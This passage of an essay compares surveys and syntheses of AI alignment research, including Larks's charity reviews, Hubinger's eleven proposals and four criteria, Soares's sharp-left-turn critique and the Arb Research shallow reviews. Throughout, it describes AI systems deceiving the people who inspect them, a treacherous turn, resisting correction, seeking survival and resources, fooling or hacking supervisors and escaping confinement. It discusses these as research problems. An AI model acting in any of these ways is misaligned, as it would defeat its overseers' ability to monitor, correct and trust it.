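| Papers and posts described | 4 | 12 |
| Of these, called "excellent" | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each organisation's spending by the number of its items described gives about $1.9 million per item for MIRI and about $100,000 per item for CHAI. Larks rightly did not make this calculation, because most of MIRI's work was not public, two of its four items were records of discussions, and CHAI's twelve were only a sample, chosen because they interested Larks most. The one excellent paper, by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, describes a way to infer the order of events without first drawing a diagram of what causes what. Judging how many CHAI papers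 it was worth requires some view of whether this kind of mathematics will matter for aligning AI.

Larks praised CHAI for engaging well with mainstream academics, but noted that not all of its research concerned existential risk. MIRI won praise for doing work that others would not do. Larks reasoned that makers of self-driving cars will meet some safety problems early and in mild forms, and will have to deal with them, but that most of the problems MIRI works on are of a different kind.

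Neither got the money, since both had enough for more than five years. Larks wrote that many of the groups doing the best research were companies or already had strong finances, while others disclosed too little to evaluate. The donation went to the Long-Term Future Fund, where a small team of managers makes grants, many of them to individual researchers. Larks calculated that the fund had granted about $4.96 million in 2021, 85 per cent of it to grants Larks would also have made. Larks had also asked the organisations which other group they would most like to see funded, and the fund was the most common answer by a wide margin. Larks warned that this question favours groups that are well known and well connected.

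The hundred or so papers in the review had little influence on this verdict. In 2018 Larks had decided against giving to another grantmaker, preferring to evaluate research directly, but three years later left the decision to the fund. The fund also did badly on disclosure, which was the reason MIRI had lost Larks's donation. Its published total of payouts was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date, and Larks relied on information the fund had shared privately, which readers could not check. Larks acknowledged this, and also told readers to assume a conflict of interest with every organisation in the review, because there were so many and some were confidential. Larks wrote the conclusion in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own first, and said it was not a recommendation.

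On the five-step test, Larks lists and sorts the work, asks most organisations the same questions about money, and reaches a verdict that changes at least one person's donations. Most other syntheses stop before the verdict. Larks skips the fourth step, however. Larks could stop funding MIRI without deciding whether MIRI was right about alignment, and a reader who thought MIRI was right would find no argument against that view in the reviews.

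### What the comments changed

Some objections changed the method. In 2018 Larks discounted charities' appeals for more than a year of runway. A commenter pointed out that a charity raising money once a year, with only twelve months of reserves, will come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks first answered that donors could rescue such a charity the following December, then decided that this was unfair to those donors and that 18 months might be a better threshold. The 2021 edition uses 18 months.

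Another comment seems to have changed how Larks described the Foundational Research Institute, which works on preventing extreme suffering. Larks had called the institute "rather negative utilitarian", and called that doctrine absurd and potentially dangerous. In its strong form, negative utilitarianism counts only the reduction of suffering. An employee replied that the staff held a range of "suffering-focused" views, of which negative utilitarianism was the most extreme. In 2021 Larks used the institute's own term but still thought the view misguided.

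CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed 14 publications that the 2018 edition had left out. He said most of CSER's researchers had started in mid-2016, so 2018 was a fairer guide to its output than earlier years. This matters for the ranking of GCRI above CSER. But the list included papers on waterbird conservation and farming, which a donor interested in AI might reasonably not count. The ranking of organisations that work on many risks depends on how much of their work a reviewer considers relevant.

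The omission of infra-Bayesianism in 2021 was more serious. Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn and decide when none of its models of the world is exactly right. A reader asked why it was missing for the second year running. Larks replied that it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and might be added later. Someone else then pointed out that MIRI had named it as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. Larks had therefore judged MIRI for two years without considering this work.

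A co-founder of Ought raised a different problem. Larks had described Ought's product Elicit as an automated research assistant that could propose research directions and review literature, and had tagged Ought's only paper that year "Capabilities", so readers could easily wonder why Elicit counted as safety work. The co-founder gave two reasons. First, Elicit was a test of breaking a task into parts that the AI does separately, starting with questions that require reading the scientific literature. Ought thinks this approach may be safer than training an AI end to end on the whole task, if it can perform as well. Second, the co-founder thought AI should become as useful for finding out what is true and making good plans as it is for persuading people.

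The first reason depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, as debate and amplification do. Larks's review covered this idea when it described Ought's earlier experiments on splitting up questions, but it did not link the idea to Elicit. A donor who did not know the theory of change would see a software company with a budget of about $2 million.

Larks also mildly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, arguing that it was expensive, dysfunctional and already had too much of the field. A commenter suggested testing this against the record, for example by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London. Larks doubted that there were enough organisations for a useful test, and said that location matters little once a reviewer has seen what an organisation produces. The commenter mostly agreed.

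### After 2021

A reader commenting on the 2021 edition asked for a 2022 update. The reader thought the survey by Thomas and Eli was a great overview, but less helpful for deciding where money would do the most good. No update followed; Larks had already written that gathering information was taking time away from analysis.

The surveys that continued deal mainly with agendas. Arb Research's 2025 review estimates how many people work on each agenda, which helps donors find neglected areas, but it does not assess what each organisation achieved with its money. The nearest thing to a successor is a pair of guides to non-profits that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in late 2024 and late 2025. He draws on his experience as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed mainly by the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and says how much money he thinks each organisation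 needs and how confident he is in it. He covers many more small groups than Larks did, but does not review their year's papers individually.

Nobody seems to have resumed Larks's full exercise by October 2026. Large grantmakers compare organisations all the time, but mostly in private. In 2021 Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $68.5 million on AI in a year, nearly fourteen times what the Long-Term Future Fund had granted in total. Larks also noted that Open Philanthropy's research was mostly about its own grants and often not public. Open Philanthropy was also hard to evaluate independently, because almost everyone able to do so had taken its money or might one day want to.

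## Comparing proposals by common criteria

Larks's figures let a donor compare how much two organisations had spent, but not the quality of their ideas. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared the ideas themselves by asking the same four questions about each proposal.

He thought that earlier writers had mostly discussed one proposal at a time, and that they had concentrated on choosing the right objective for an AI and neglected whether training would make the AI pursue it. He warned that the versions he described were his own, and that the people who had proposed the plans might not endorse them.

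### The four criteria

For outer alignment, Hubinger asks whether people would like the result if a model actually tried to achieve the objective that developers train it on. Inner alignment is about whether anything ensures that the trained model is trying to achieve that objective.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains inner alignment in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape* by analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, but people ended up wanting food, status and pleasure. Pursuing these goals led our ancestors to have children, but now that people have birth control, it often doesn't. Training likewise selects a network for doing well on the training data, and a network could do well there while pursuing any of many different goals. Hubinger thinks developers could plausibly catch a model that has picked up a slightly wrong goal. A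 model that hides its goal during training would be much harder to catch, because it would be working against the people inspecting it.

The other two criteria are about whether anyone would use the plan. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger includes these criteria because doing nothing is safe but leaves the world as it was.

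A commenter on the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* doubted that training competitiveness and performance competitiveness were separate criteria. If more training always improves a system, the commenter argued, the only quantity is how much performance a given amount of money buys. Others replied that most training methods level off eventually, and that a developer bears the cost of training once, while poor performance affects every use of the system. These replies seem right unless a rival has a method that keeps improving, in which case the two criteria tend to merge.

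### Debate, microscope AI and amplification

Three of the eleven show how differently the plans do on the four questions.

In Hubinger's version of debate, the method described in the first section, each debater can question earlier copies of its opponent in front of the judge. The debaters also get transparency tools, methods for seeing what goes on inside a model. A debater can win by showing the judge evidence of dangerous thinking in its opponent.

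Microscope AI draws on the work of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers train a model only to predict data and use transparency tools to check that it is not pursuing any goal. They then study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world, and people make the decisions.

The third plan is a form of the amplification that Shah compared with debate. Hubinger writes M for the model and Amp(M) for a person answering questions with M's help. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, training time and model size, M and Amp(M) would eventually give the same answers, and M would answer as Shah's enormous tree of people would. Each time the training target changes, the person and the current model inspect the new model for deception. Hubinger calls these inspections intermittent oversight.

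| | Debate with transparency tools | Microscope AI | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether honest, helpful advice is the best way to win | Probably fails for a perfect predictor, though perhaps not for real ones | Depends on whether the tree of people gives good answers |
| Inner alignment | Debaters must learn to expose each other's deception | Tools must detect any pursuit of goals inside the model | Checks must catch deception before the model learns to hide it |
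| Training competitiveness | Self-play has worked well in games, but a human judge slows it down | Good for training predictors, unknown for extracting what they know | Good for language and reasoning, if models can pass the checks |
| Performance competitiveness | Very strong in theory | The biggest doubt, because people have to act on the knowledge themselves | Depends on whether people can always split hard tasks into easier ones |

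Of the criteria, inner alignment raises the most awkward problems. In debate, the second debater has to argue for an answer it may not believe, so a simple ban on deception would also rule out debate. Developers would also seem to need deceptive models to train debaters to catch them, and they are trying not to build such models.

Microscope AI depends on a clear difference between predicting and pursuing a goal, and Hubinger is not sure there is one. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?" probably has to search for good actions internally.

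For amplification, Hubinger hopes that the overseer can check for myopia, a simpler property than deception. He calls a model myopic if it chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the tree of people would say, and ignores what its answers will cause. A myopic model should have no reason to deceive anyone. A reader objected that deception might cascade. A new model could realise that its goals differ from people's and decide to hide this, and the previous model could then realise the same about itself while helping the person inspect the new one. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. The overseer would have to catch models that were not yet deceptive but would become so, which he thought could be quite difficult.

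The performance row contains the only mathematical result. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's work on debate with cross-examination includes a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing time of the answer to any problem in a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. Two other plans, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, reach only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference may be very small in practice.

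Outer alignment is the criterion that people have questioned most. Hubinger rates microscope AI lower on it because Christiano argued that a perfect predictor might contain something that pursues its own ends. A reader asked why this was a failure of outer alignment, since the model would secretly be doing something other than predicting. Hubinger answered that he judges outer alignment by the model that does best on the objective, so if the best possible predictor is dangerous, the problem is the objective of perfect prediction.

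Shah doubted this way of judging proposals because the best possible policy for almost any objective is arguably to tamper with the score. Nearly every plan would then fail the first criterion, outer alignment, so it could not separate good plans from bad ones. Hubinger partly allows for this, saying that failing outer alignment need not rule out microscope AI if the tools prevent the danger in practice. But that would make the first row of the table less important than it appears, and the second more important.

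### Does the paper rank the proposals?

"An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" does not rank the proposals. Hubinger says he chose their order for teaching and that it implies nothing about importance. He does compare some of them, though. He finds imitative amplification easier to analyse than approval-based amplification, which trains the model to win a person's approval and so rewards it for fooling that person. He also singles out STEM AI, a plan to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics and keep it from thinking about people at all. Because its safety depends on that restriction, it is the only one of the eleven that could not help with later alignment research.

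One reader graded all eleven proposals on two other criteria: how competitive the system would be at taking over the world, and whether the reader would trust it in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got "very low" on competitiveness and "high" on trust. Debate got "medium-low" and "low", and imitative amplification with intermittent oversight got "medium" and "low".

Narrow reward modelling, in which an AI learns from human feedback what to aim for in one limited area, received surprisingly good grades of "high" and "medium". When another reader asked why, the grader answered partly that amplification selects for whatever scores well, which in the end is likely to be something bad. The grader also admitted that narrow reward modelling still had important unsolved problems, which left "wiggle room to be hopeful". So narrow reward modelling got a better grade partly because nobody had worked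 it out in detail. Anyone who ranks proposals at different stages of development has this problem, and Hubinger's four questions reduce it only by making the gaps easier to see.

His comparison does suggest that better transparency tools are worth developing, even for someone who cannot choose between debate and amplification. He noted in the comments that all the plans need at least some ability to see inside models for inner alignment to work.

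### How many proposals are there?

Shah summarised the paper for his newsletter and noticed that seven of the eleven plans combine a recursive technique for outer alignment with a technique for robustness. The recursive technique, in which AI systems help people evaluate the next AI system, is debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. The robustness technique is transparency tools, intermittent oversight or relaxed adversarial training, which trains the model directly to avoid whatever the overseer considers catastrophic. Two more plans combine a non-recursive technique with a robustness technique. The other two, microscope AI and STEM AI, fit neither pattern.

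Seven of the eleven plans have the same form, so their chances of success are not independent, particularly since Shah had argued a few months earlier that debate and amplification would probably work or fail together. In the comments on the forum version, Hubinger said that researchers had not yet explored the full range of approaches and that he would be excited to see new ones. A reader agreed and made a similar point about the whole field. The convergence might mean that the direction is promising, but a more varied set of approaches might have a better chance of success.

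Richard Ngo asked why Hubinger had picked these eleven, when anyone could make more by recombining the parts. He proposed six scales on which any such plan has a position:

1. how much it relies on good supervision by people
2. how much it depends on building a particular structure, such as a tree of AI systems with subtasks
3. how far it sets AI systems against one another
4. how much it uses ordinary language
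5. how much it requires people to understand the insides of the model
6. how much depends on the data or environment used in training

On the first scale, imitative amplification requires the most from people, because they have to identify a good action at every step. Approval-based amplification requires them only to recognise a good action, and ordinary reinforcement learning only a good outcome. Ngo wanted to use the scales to come up with new plans as well as sort existing ones. For example, he wondered about adding competition between AI systems to STEM AI, perhaps modelled on how scientists work.

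Ngo also suggested asking how much a plan would help if certain assumptions about the future held, and then, separately, how likely those assumptions were. He preferred this to a single overall chance of success, which can mislead when nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. The suggestion is probably more useful than the scales. Two people who disagree about a plan could find out whether they disagree about the plan itself or about the future, so a table of common criteria would come close to identifying their cruxes. Few people took up the suggestion. Almost two years later, a reader remarked that Ngo's post had drawn only a few comments and one link from another post.

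Gordon Seidoh Worley asked for ways to group approaches to alignment, and Hubinger recommended his own paper. Worley replied that he had reread it before asking and that it had not helped him improve his existing taxonomy. The paper explained each proposal and grouped them only incidentally.

Other readers wanted someone to maintain an up-to-date version. Hubinger would not commit to this, but thought he might write a new one every year if he had help. He pointed readers to a later proposal, AI safety via market making, which includes an evaluation on the same four criteria.

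### What the criteria cannot compare

Hubinger covers only plans to build advanced AI directly with machine learning. He explicitly leaves out fundamentally different ways of building AI, other powerful technologies that would make advanced AI unnecessary, and worldwide agreement not to build it.

Hubinger's four criteria would not work well for some proposals. Agent foundations, for example, has no training objective to assess for outer alignment and no training procedure whose cost a team could estimate. An agreement not to build advanced AI would fail on performance competitiveness by design. A supporter of either could fairly object that the criteria assume people should try to align systems of the present kind, which is the main point in dispute. Hubinger is open about this limit, and the comparison is still useful among people who share that assumption.

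Natural abstractions falls outside the comparison for a different reason, since it is not a plan for building anything. It could still matter a great deal to the plans in the table. Microscope AI, for instance, would presumably work much better if models learn concepts that people already have.

### Sorting by threat model

Nanda published a shorter version of his overview at the end of 2021 as *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*. In it, he asks why researchers think their work will help. One common reason is that the work addresses a threat model, an account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and he describes three of these.

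In a treacherous turn, an AI with goals of its own behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. In Christiano's scenario, "you get what you measure", developers train AI systems on things that are easy to measure, such as economic growth instead of prosperity. By the time people see the harm, the economy depends on these systems, as it does on fossil fuels, and is hard to change. In the third scenario, from Andrew Critch, many parties acquire powerful AI at about the same time and fail to cooperate, and the resulting conflict harms humanity.

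Hubinger's table has no row for failures of cooperation among many operators and many AI systems. Every company could have a model that passes all four of his tests, and the catastrophe Critch describes could still happen. Nanda points out that researchers usually think of alignment as making an AI cooperate with its operator, which is a different problem.

Because Nanda sorts by threat model, he can include work that Hubinger's criteria cannot cover, but he does not assess how well each kind of work would prevent the catastrophe it is aimed at. He also needs four more headings: plans for building safe AI, work that seems good in many scenarios, work to clear up basic confusions, and efforts to bring more people into the field. He refers readers who want more plans to Hubinger.

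He planned to end with the beliefs that cause most of the disagreement between researchers. His outline lists how soon advanced AI will arrive, whether people will build it with present methods, whether progress will be gradual, and how hard alignment is. A full treatment would have brought the overview much closer to a comparison, but the longer draft is now marked "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date".

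Nanda's choice of entries also depended on what he knew. He had described the three plans for safe AI in his overview (amplification, debate and Stuart Russell's proposal that AI should learn people's goals from their behaviour) as the most prominent. A commenter who had written papers on corrigibility asked why it was missing. Nanda changed the text to say that these were the three he knew most about. This was more accurate, and it let readers see that a proposal might be missing only because he knew less about it.

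### One difficulty as the standard for everyone

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published by Nate Soares in July 2022, judges each plan by a single criterion, which is whether it would help with what he called the sharp left turn if it succeeded on its own terms. Soares, then the head of MIRI, believed the field was neglecting this problem. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far beyond the situations it was trained in, while whatever made it behave well will not. He compares this with human history, in which people's abilities grew enormously through culture and textbooks, without much change in their genes, and they ended up inventing birth control.

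Soares's question is not on Hubinger's list, though it is close to inner alignment. Hubinger asks whether training will produce a model that pursues the right objective. Soares thinks much of an AI's ability may come from somewhere other than training, so corrections that developers make during training may not affect that ability.

One of Soares's examples is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano's project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The researchers want to train a second AI system to report what the first one knows, including anything its makers would want to hear about. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of animals throughout evolution. The scanners might get very good at reading what an animal sees, then fail when one species invents language and starts to think about abstract mathematics. If the reporting system became just as capable in order to keep up,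 the researchers would have to make sure that it was honest too.

His tally of the field was roughly this:

- Three approaches, all with support from MIRI, attacked part of the problem.
- Natural abstractions might help if it succeeded far better than he expected, and so might a very ambitious form of interpretability.
- Two approaches could make things slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem.
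- Nine or more assumed the problem away or tried to get round it.

He judged the plans by whether they aimed at the right thing, not by their chance of success, so he praised natural abstractions even though he did not expect it to work. He also said it was no coincidence that he favoured people MIRI supported, because MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose new work he thought would help with the problem. That is reasonable if he is right about where the difficulty lies, but a reader who doubts this will mostly learn from the tally how far each agenda is from MIRI's view.

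### What the people he criticised replied

Most of Soares's examples are imagined conversations. He apologised for any misrepresentations and explained that he had shown the text to only a few of the people discussed because doing so had delayed it. One commenter thought he should have criticised people's published work instead.

Several of the people Soares discussed said he had misdescribed their work. Wentworth said he had never spent much time on the project Soares described as his main one. He was working on how AI systems represent abstractions, which is closer to what Soares wanted. Someone who co-wrote the paper on truthful AI said nobody had offered truthfulness as a solution to the hard part of alignment. The same person thought criticism of Hubinger's plans should start from his published list of eleven, rather than from a conversation, as Soares's had. Someone working on ELK said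 it was meant as one ingredient of a solution to outer alignment, not as a way to deal with the sharp left turn.

Stuart Armstrong's case is the most discouraging, because quoting him accurately was not enough to get his position right. Soares could not understand Armstrong's views from his public writing, so Soares's section on him used real quotations from Armstrong and a colleague. Armstrong still replied that Soares had focused on having the AI ask people to label ambiguous examples, a minor part of the method that Armstrong had repeatedly tried to play down.

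Other replies addressed the standard itself. Christiano listed four ways an AI might gain abilities outside its main training: it might search for solutions internally, patterns of thought inside it might compete until the strongest took over, it might work out better ways to think, or it might build new algorithms with risks of their own. He thought some were real problems, but none seemed fatal to ARC's approach. He asked Soares for a concrete description of an AI's thinking that would defeat that approach. He found the sharp left turn too vague to help, although he thought he understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI.

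Wentworth objected to this demand. He argued that if the hard part of a problem is finding a precise way to state it, a researcher who works only on precise statements will always miss the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular plans, not stating it formally. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer to stop defending against a known attack because the real danger is the attacks nobody has thought of. Wentworth replied that he basically accepted this. Such changes of position on a disputed point are rare in these syntheses.

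### The cruxes, and whether anyone could settle them

Christiano agreed with a commenter that one of the discussion's two cruxes was how well researchers already understand the problem. If they understand it as well as Soares thinks, it makes sense to set aside plans that do not address it, but if they don't, these plans may be the best way to learn what the problem is.

Shah guessed that Soares believes there is roughly one natural way for a mind to be highly capable, and that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will arrive at it. On this view, the AI's jumble of abilities would then turn into something much more capable, and its good behaviour would not keep up. Shah thought this unlikely and said that was why his own plans did not address it. His answer would change under a weaker claim, that there are many ways to be highly capable and the dangerous one is only the default, because closer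 supervision during training might then lead to a different one. Ngo, whom Soares had grouped with Shah, gave Soares's view perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being right and wanted more people to prepare for it.

Shah's claim meets the fourth step of the test because he says what he believes, what depends on it and why his research differs from what Soares wants. Evidence for the claim is harder to get. Some people had said they would change their minds if AI systems turned out to be unusually bad at learning ethical behaviour. Soares replied that his view did not predict this, or much advance evidence beyond what already existed. If he is right, nobody can use present systems to settle the dispute before it matters. Researchers could perhaps make some progress on Shah's weaker claim by testing whether different kinds of supervision change how a model solves problems and not only what it answers.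 But a positive result in today's models would not prove that the same happens in far more capable ones.

### Wider coverage and a broader verdict in 2025

Arb Research's 2025 review covers far more agendas than Hubinger did. But its shared list of problems reflects one author's account of the core ones and, unlike Hubinger's questions, does not show what would have to go right for a plan to work.

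In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that rejects every existing approach at once. One reader took its argument to begin with the claim that no alignment plan works even on paper. Another reader, discussing the title, focused on what the book means by "current techniques". If the phrase covers only the AI companies' plans, a sufficiently different plan from someone outside them does not refute the title. If it covers more, such a plan might count against the book, and somebody would have to examine it in detail, as Hubinger did with the eleven proposals he reviewed.

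## Surveys of research agendas and their categories

Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on their agenda survey in the summer of 2022. Thomas wrote roughly 85 per cent of it while on a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. His mentor was Wentworth, whose own agenda is in the survey.

### The 2022 table and its opinions

Thomas and Eli start with a table of 24 approaches. Most are organisations, but some are a professor's laboratory or one person's idea. For each, they list the problem it focuses on, its work on that problem and how many people it has. For ARC, they list "inaccessible information" as the problem, ELK and tests of whether language models could seek power as the work, and three researchers.

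The problem column shows that OpenAI and Ought had both chosen scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check. The size column is harder to use because it mixes researchers, technical staff, full-time equivalents and doctoral students. Thomas and Eli put a question mark beside some of the problems, including Anthropic's and Redwood's, because they were not sure what those groups were trying to solve.

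Thomas set out no criteria for his opinions, but he often asked how an approach would get the right goals into a system trained by deep learning. Stuart Armstrong's approach, for example, starts from the fact that training data usually fit several interpretations. If every lion in a set of photographs is in a desert and every husky is in snow, a model may learn to recognise the animals or only the backgrounds. Armstrong wants the AI to keep all the interpretations that fit and then choose a safe one. Thomas liked this but could not see how to build it into the training of a neural network. He had the same doubt about Stuart Russell's plan at CHAI, in which the AI is unsure what people want and so defers to them, and about related work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell. He added that a way to apply Hadfield-Menell's idea in deep learning would change his mind completely.

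Thomas and Eli each give an opinion on several approaches, and their comments sometimes show why they disagree. Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company, was studying how to do good research on a problem that allows only one attempt. Thomas had mixed feelings about this work and thought it would be more useful if there was plenty of time. Eli was more positive, and said this was probably because he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, in 25 to 30 years. Thomas expected it in about ten.

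Eli, who had worked at Ought, also put a probability on each step of its theory of change. He gave a 10 per cent chance that AI with supervised reasoning would keep up with ordinary training. If it did, he gave a 3 per cent chance that it would also be much safer, and if both held, a 1 per cent chance that Ought would build AGI or strongly influence whoever did. The product is 0.003 per cent. Given the stakes, he thought the work might still be worth funding, but it did not look like one of the best options. He admitted that the numbers were off the cuff, but giving one for each step lets a supporter of Ought see which to dispute.

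The most direct comparison is in a footnote, where Thomas was enthusiastic about Conjecture's plan to have AI do alignment research but pessimistic about OpenAI's. He explained that Conjecture would use only models trained to predict text, with no reinforcement learning to give them goals, while OpenAI's method involved building agents. When Hubinger assessed microscope AI, he doubted that prediction and goal-seeking are so easy to separate, and the same doubt could apply to Thomas's distinction.

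Thomas and Eli also charted where each group's leaders seemed to stand on the two questions behind most of the disagreement, how hard alignment is and how promising it is to automate it. The positions were guesses, which they preferred to leaving a group out. They were counting on Cunningham's law, the idea that the best way to get the right answer on the internet is to post a wrong one. This worked fairly well. People connected with the Center for AI Safety, DeepMind, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the work on truthful AI corrected or clarified their entries, and a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research supplied that group's description.

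### What a shallow review contains

Gavin's 2023 review and its successors are organised mainly by agenda, so a large company can appear in many places. In 2023 he included any agenda that he had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. By 2025 the team had something like a definition, under which papers belong to the same agenda if they have similar methods or aims, or if the same circle of people leads and writes them.

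As a result, the agendas differ greatly in size. Steven Byrnes is the only full-time researcher on his agenda, which is to work out which circuits in the brain give people their social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. Iterative alignment is the ordinary practice of adjusting a model until its outputs are what its makers want. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that more than a thousand people worked on it, and called it a "non-agenda".

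| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on each entry | Not given | About one hour | About two hours |
| Main categories | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Make AI solve it; Theory; Labs with miscellaneous efforts | Understand existing models; Control the thing; Safety by design; Make AI solve it; Theory; Miscellaneous | Labs; Black-box safety; White-box safety; Safety by construction; Make AI solve it; Theory; Multi-agent first; Evals |
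| Money | Total resources | Publicly announced funding | Names of funders |
| Possible criteria | Five from Yudkowsky, unscored | Core problems, target case, broad approach | Core problems, target case, general approach |

For the 2025 edition, Arb Research reviewed a year of alignment preprints, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter. The team collected more than 2,000 links, kept about 700 and sorted them into roughly 75 agendas. The categories include black-box work, which tests or adjusts a model from the outside, white-box work, which looks at its internals, and evals, which test what models can do and tend to do. A new category, "Multi-agent first", covers work on interactions among many people and many AI systems, which Hubinger's criteria left out.

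Each edition arranges its agendas as a tree of categories and subcategories. In 2024 the team noticed that a lot of the best work had ended up under "Miscellaneous", and wondered whether the problem was the categories or the tree structure itself. In 2025 they kept the tree but allowed people and papers to appear on several branches. The categories still don't follow one principle. Black-box and white-box are kinds of method, "Make AI solve it" is a strategy, and "Multi-agent first" is closer to a view of what the problem is. Byrnes's agenda has moved from "Control the thing" to "Safety by construction", although its one-sentence summary is almost unchanged.

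Unlearning, or making a trained model forget something, is a good example of a full entry in 2025. Arb Research files it under black-box safety but describes it as a mixture of black-box and white-box methods. The theory of change is that developers could erase dangerous knowledge, such as virology or hacking, more cheaply than by retraining the model. The entry also includes the names of 16 researchers, 18 outputs, a list of funders, links to related agendas and an estimate of 10 to 50 full-time equivalents. The only listed critique is a paper whose title describes existing tests of unlearning as inconclusive. Some of the outputs, including *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, also read like critiques, and a reader who checked only the critiques would miss them.

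The estimates of people and money support only rough conclusions. The estimate for iterative alignment was about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. It is much more likely that the team counted differently than that half of these people left. In 2023 Gavin estimated funding for reward learning at about $12.2 million, the figure for the whole of CHAI. A year later the team counted only publicly announced grants and got "more than $1,500" for much the same work. They had hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, but admitted that this was hard.

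The 2025 edition ends with a list of organisations that were active but had published nothing that year, and a "graveyard" of those known to be inactive. This partly answers Gavin's complaint in 2023 that nobody kept track of what people had abandoned. Readers can also find this out by comparing editions. In 2023 he listed OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to align an AI that could do alignment research as well as a person, with perhaps 30 people and about $100 million of computing power. The 2024 edition lists several smaller OpenAI teams and notes that two of the company's senior safety people had left. In 2025 Arb Research recorded "No named successor to Superalignment" and listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None".

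The first three editions came out at the end of the year, and no 2026 edition had appeared by early October. The team had said it was considering updating the review continuously instead.

### Five criteria and no scores

Every main entry in the 2023 review has a line for five criteria that Gavin took from Yudkowsky: whether a project has trustworthy leaders, can keep dangerous results to itself, has good security, is committed to the common good, and has what Yudkowsky calls an alignment mindset. In many entries, Gavin put a question mark after them. He called this "Chekhov's evaluation", after the rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later, and said he wanted to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another.

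Scoring the criteria would have caused trouble, and they don't suit some entries well. Security and secrecy matter a great deal at a company that is close to building AGI, but much less to one person writing about the mathematics of optimisation. Still, the DeepMind and Byrnes entries contain the same line, so readers learn nothing about either from it.

The critiques field had more potential, but about 20 of the roughly 55 entries from 2023 leave it blank or contain a question mark. Readers cannot tell whether nobody had criticised the agenda or Gavin had not found the criticism. In 2024 the team often wrote "not found", which is clearer. The critiques that are listed are mostly surnames with links. The 2024 entry on shard theory, the idea that an AI's behaviour comes from many competing influences learned in training, lists eight critics without describing any of their objections.

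The FOCAL laboratory, which works on game theory for advanced AI, supplied its own critique, saying that its theory of change is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". This is more useful than a list of names because it identifies a step in the argument that might fail.

### Davidad's problems and Ngo's grid

In 2024 the team replaced Yudkowsky's criteria with the "orthodox" problems mentioned in the first section. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had published the list in August 2023 with his hopes for solving each problem. The team guessed which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded, much as Soares had asked whether plans would help if they worked on their own terms. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the 2025 edition's website, gives the number of agendas for each problem.

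| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| 1. Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| 2. Corrigibility is "anti-natural", because an AI with a goal has reason to resist correction | 6 |
| 3. Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| 4. Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| 5. Most goals lead an AI to seek survival and resources | 8 |
| 6. Plans that would solve the problem may be too complex for people to check | 0 |
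| 7. Superintelligent AI can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| 8. Superintelligent AI can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| 9. People may be unable to bargain with superintelligent AI as equals | 3 |
| 10. AI with humanlike goals is not necessarily safe | 3 |
| 11. Somebody else may deploy unsafe AI first | 3 |
| 12. A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| 13. The way out of danger should be fair to everyone | 4 |

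An agenda can have several marks, and 79 of the 128 marks in the table belong to three problems (1, 4 and 7). Corrigibility, with six agendas, may be neglected compared with fragile values, which has 24, but the table is weak evidence for this because a one-person project counts as much as a large team.

The zero for the sixth problem is odd, because the team could reasonably have counted debate there as well as under the seventh.

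A mark records only an aim, so a modest agenda can get as many marks as an ambitious one. In 2024 the team gave five marks to activation engineering, which changes a model's internal signals to steer its answers. Part of activation engineering's theory of change was to "slightly encourage the model to be nice". The team also gave five to Davidad's own line of work, which would let an AI act only when it can prove that the action is safe.

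A deeper difficulty is that some of the problems are disputed claims. MIRI and its critics disagree, for example, about whether corrigibility is "anti-natural". In 2024 the team left out the marks for iterative alignment and wrote that "this agenda implicitly questions this framing". That is a fair answer and close to a crux, but the team did not explain which of the 13 problems a supporter of iterative alignment would reject, or why.

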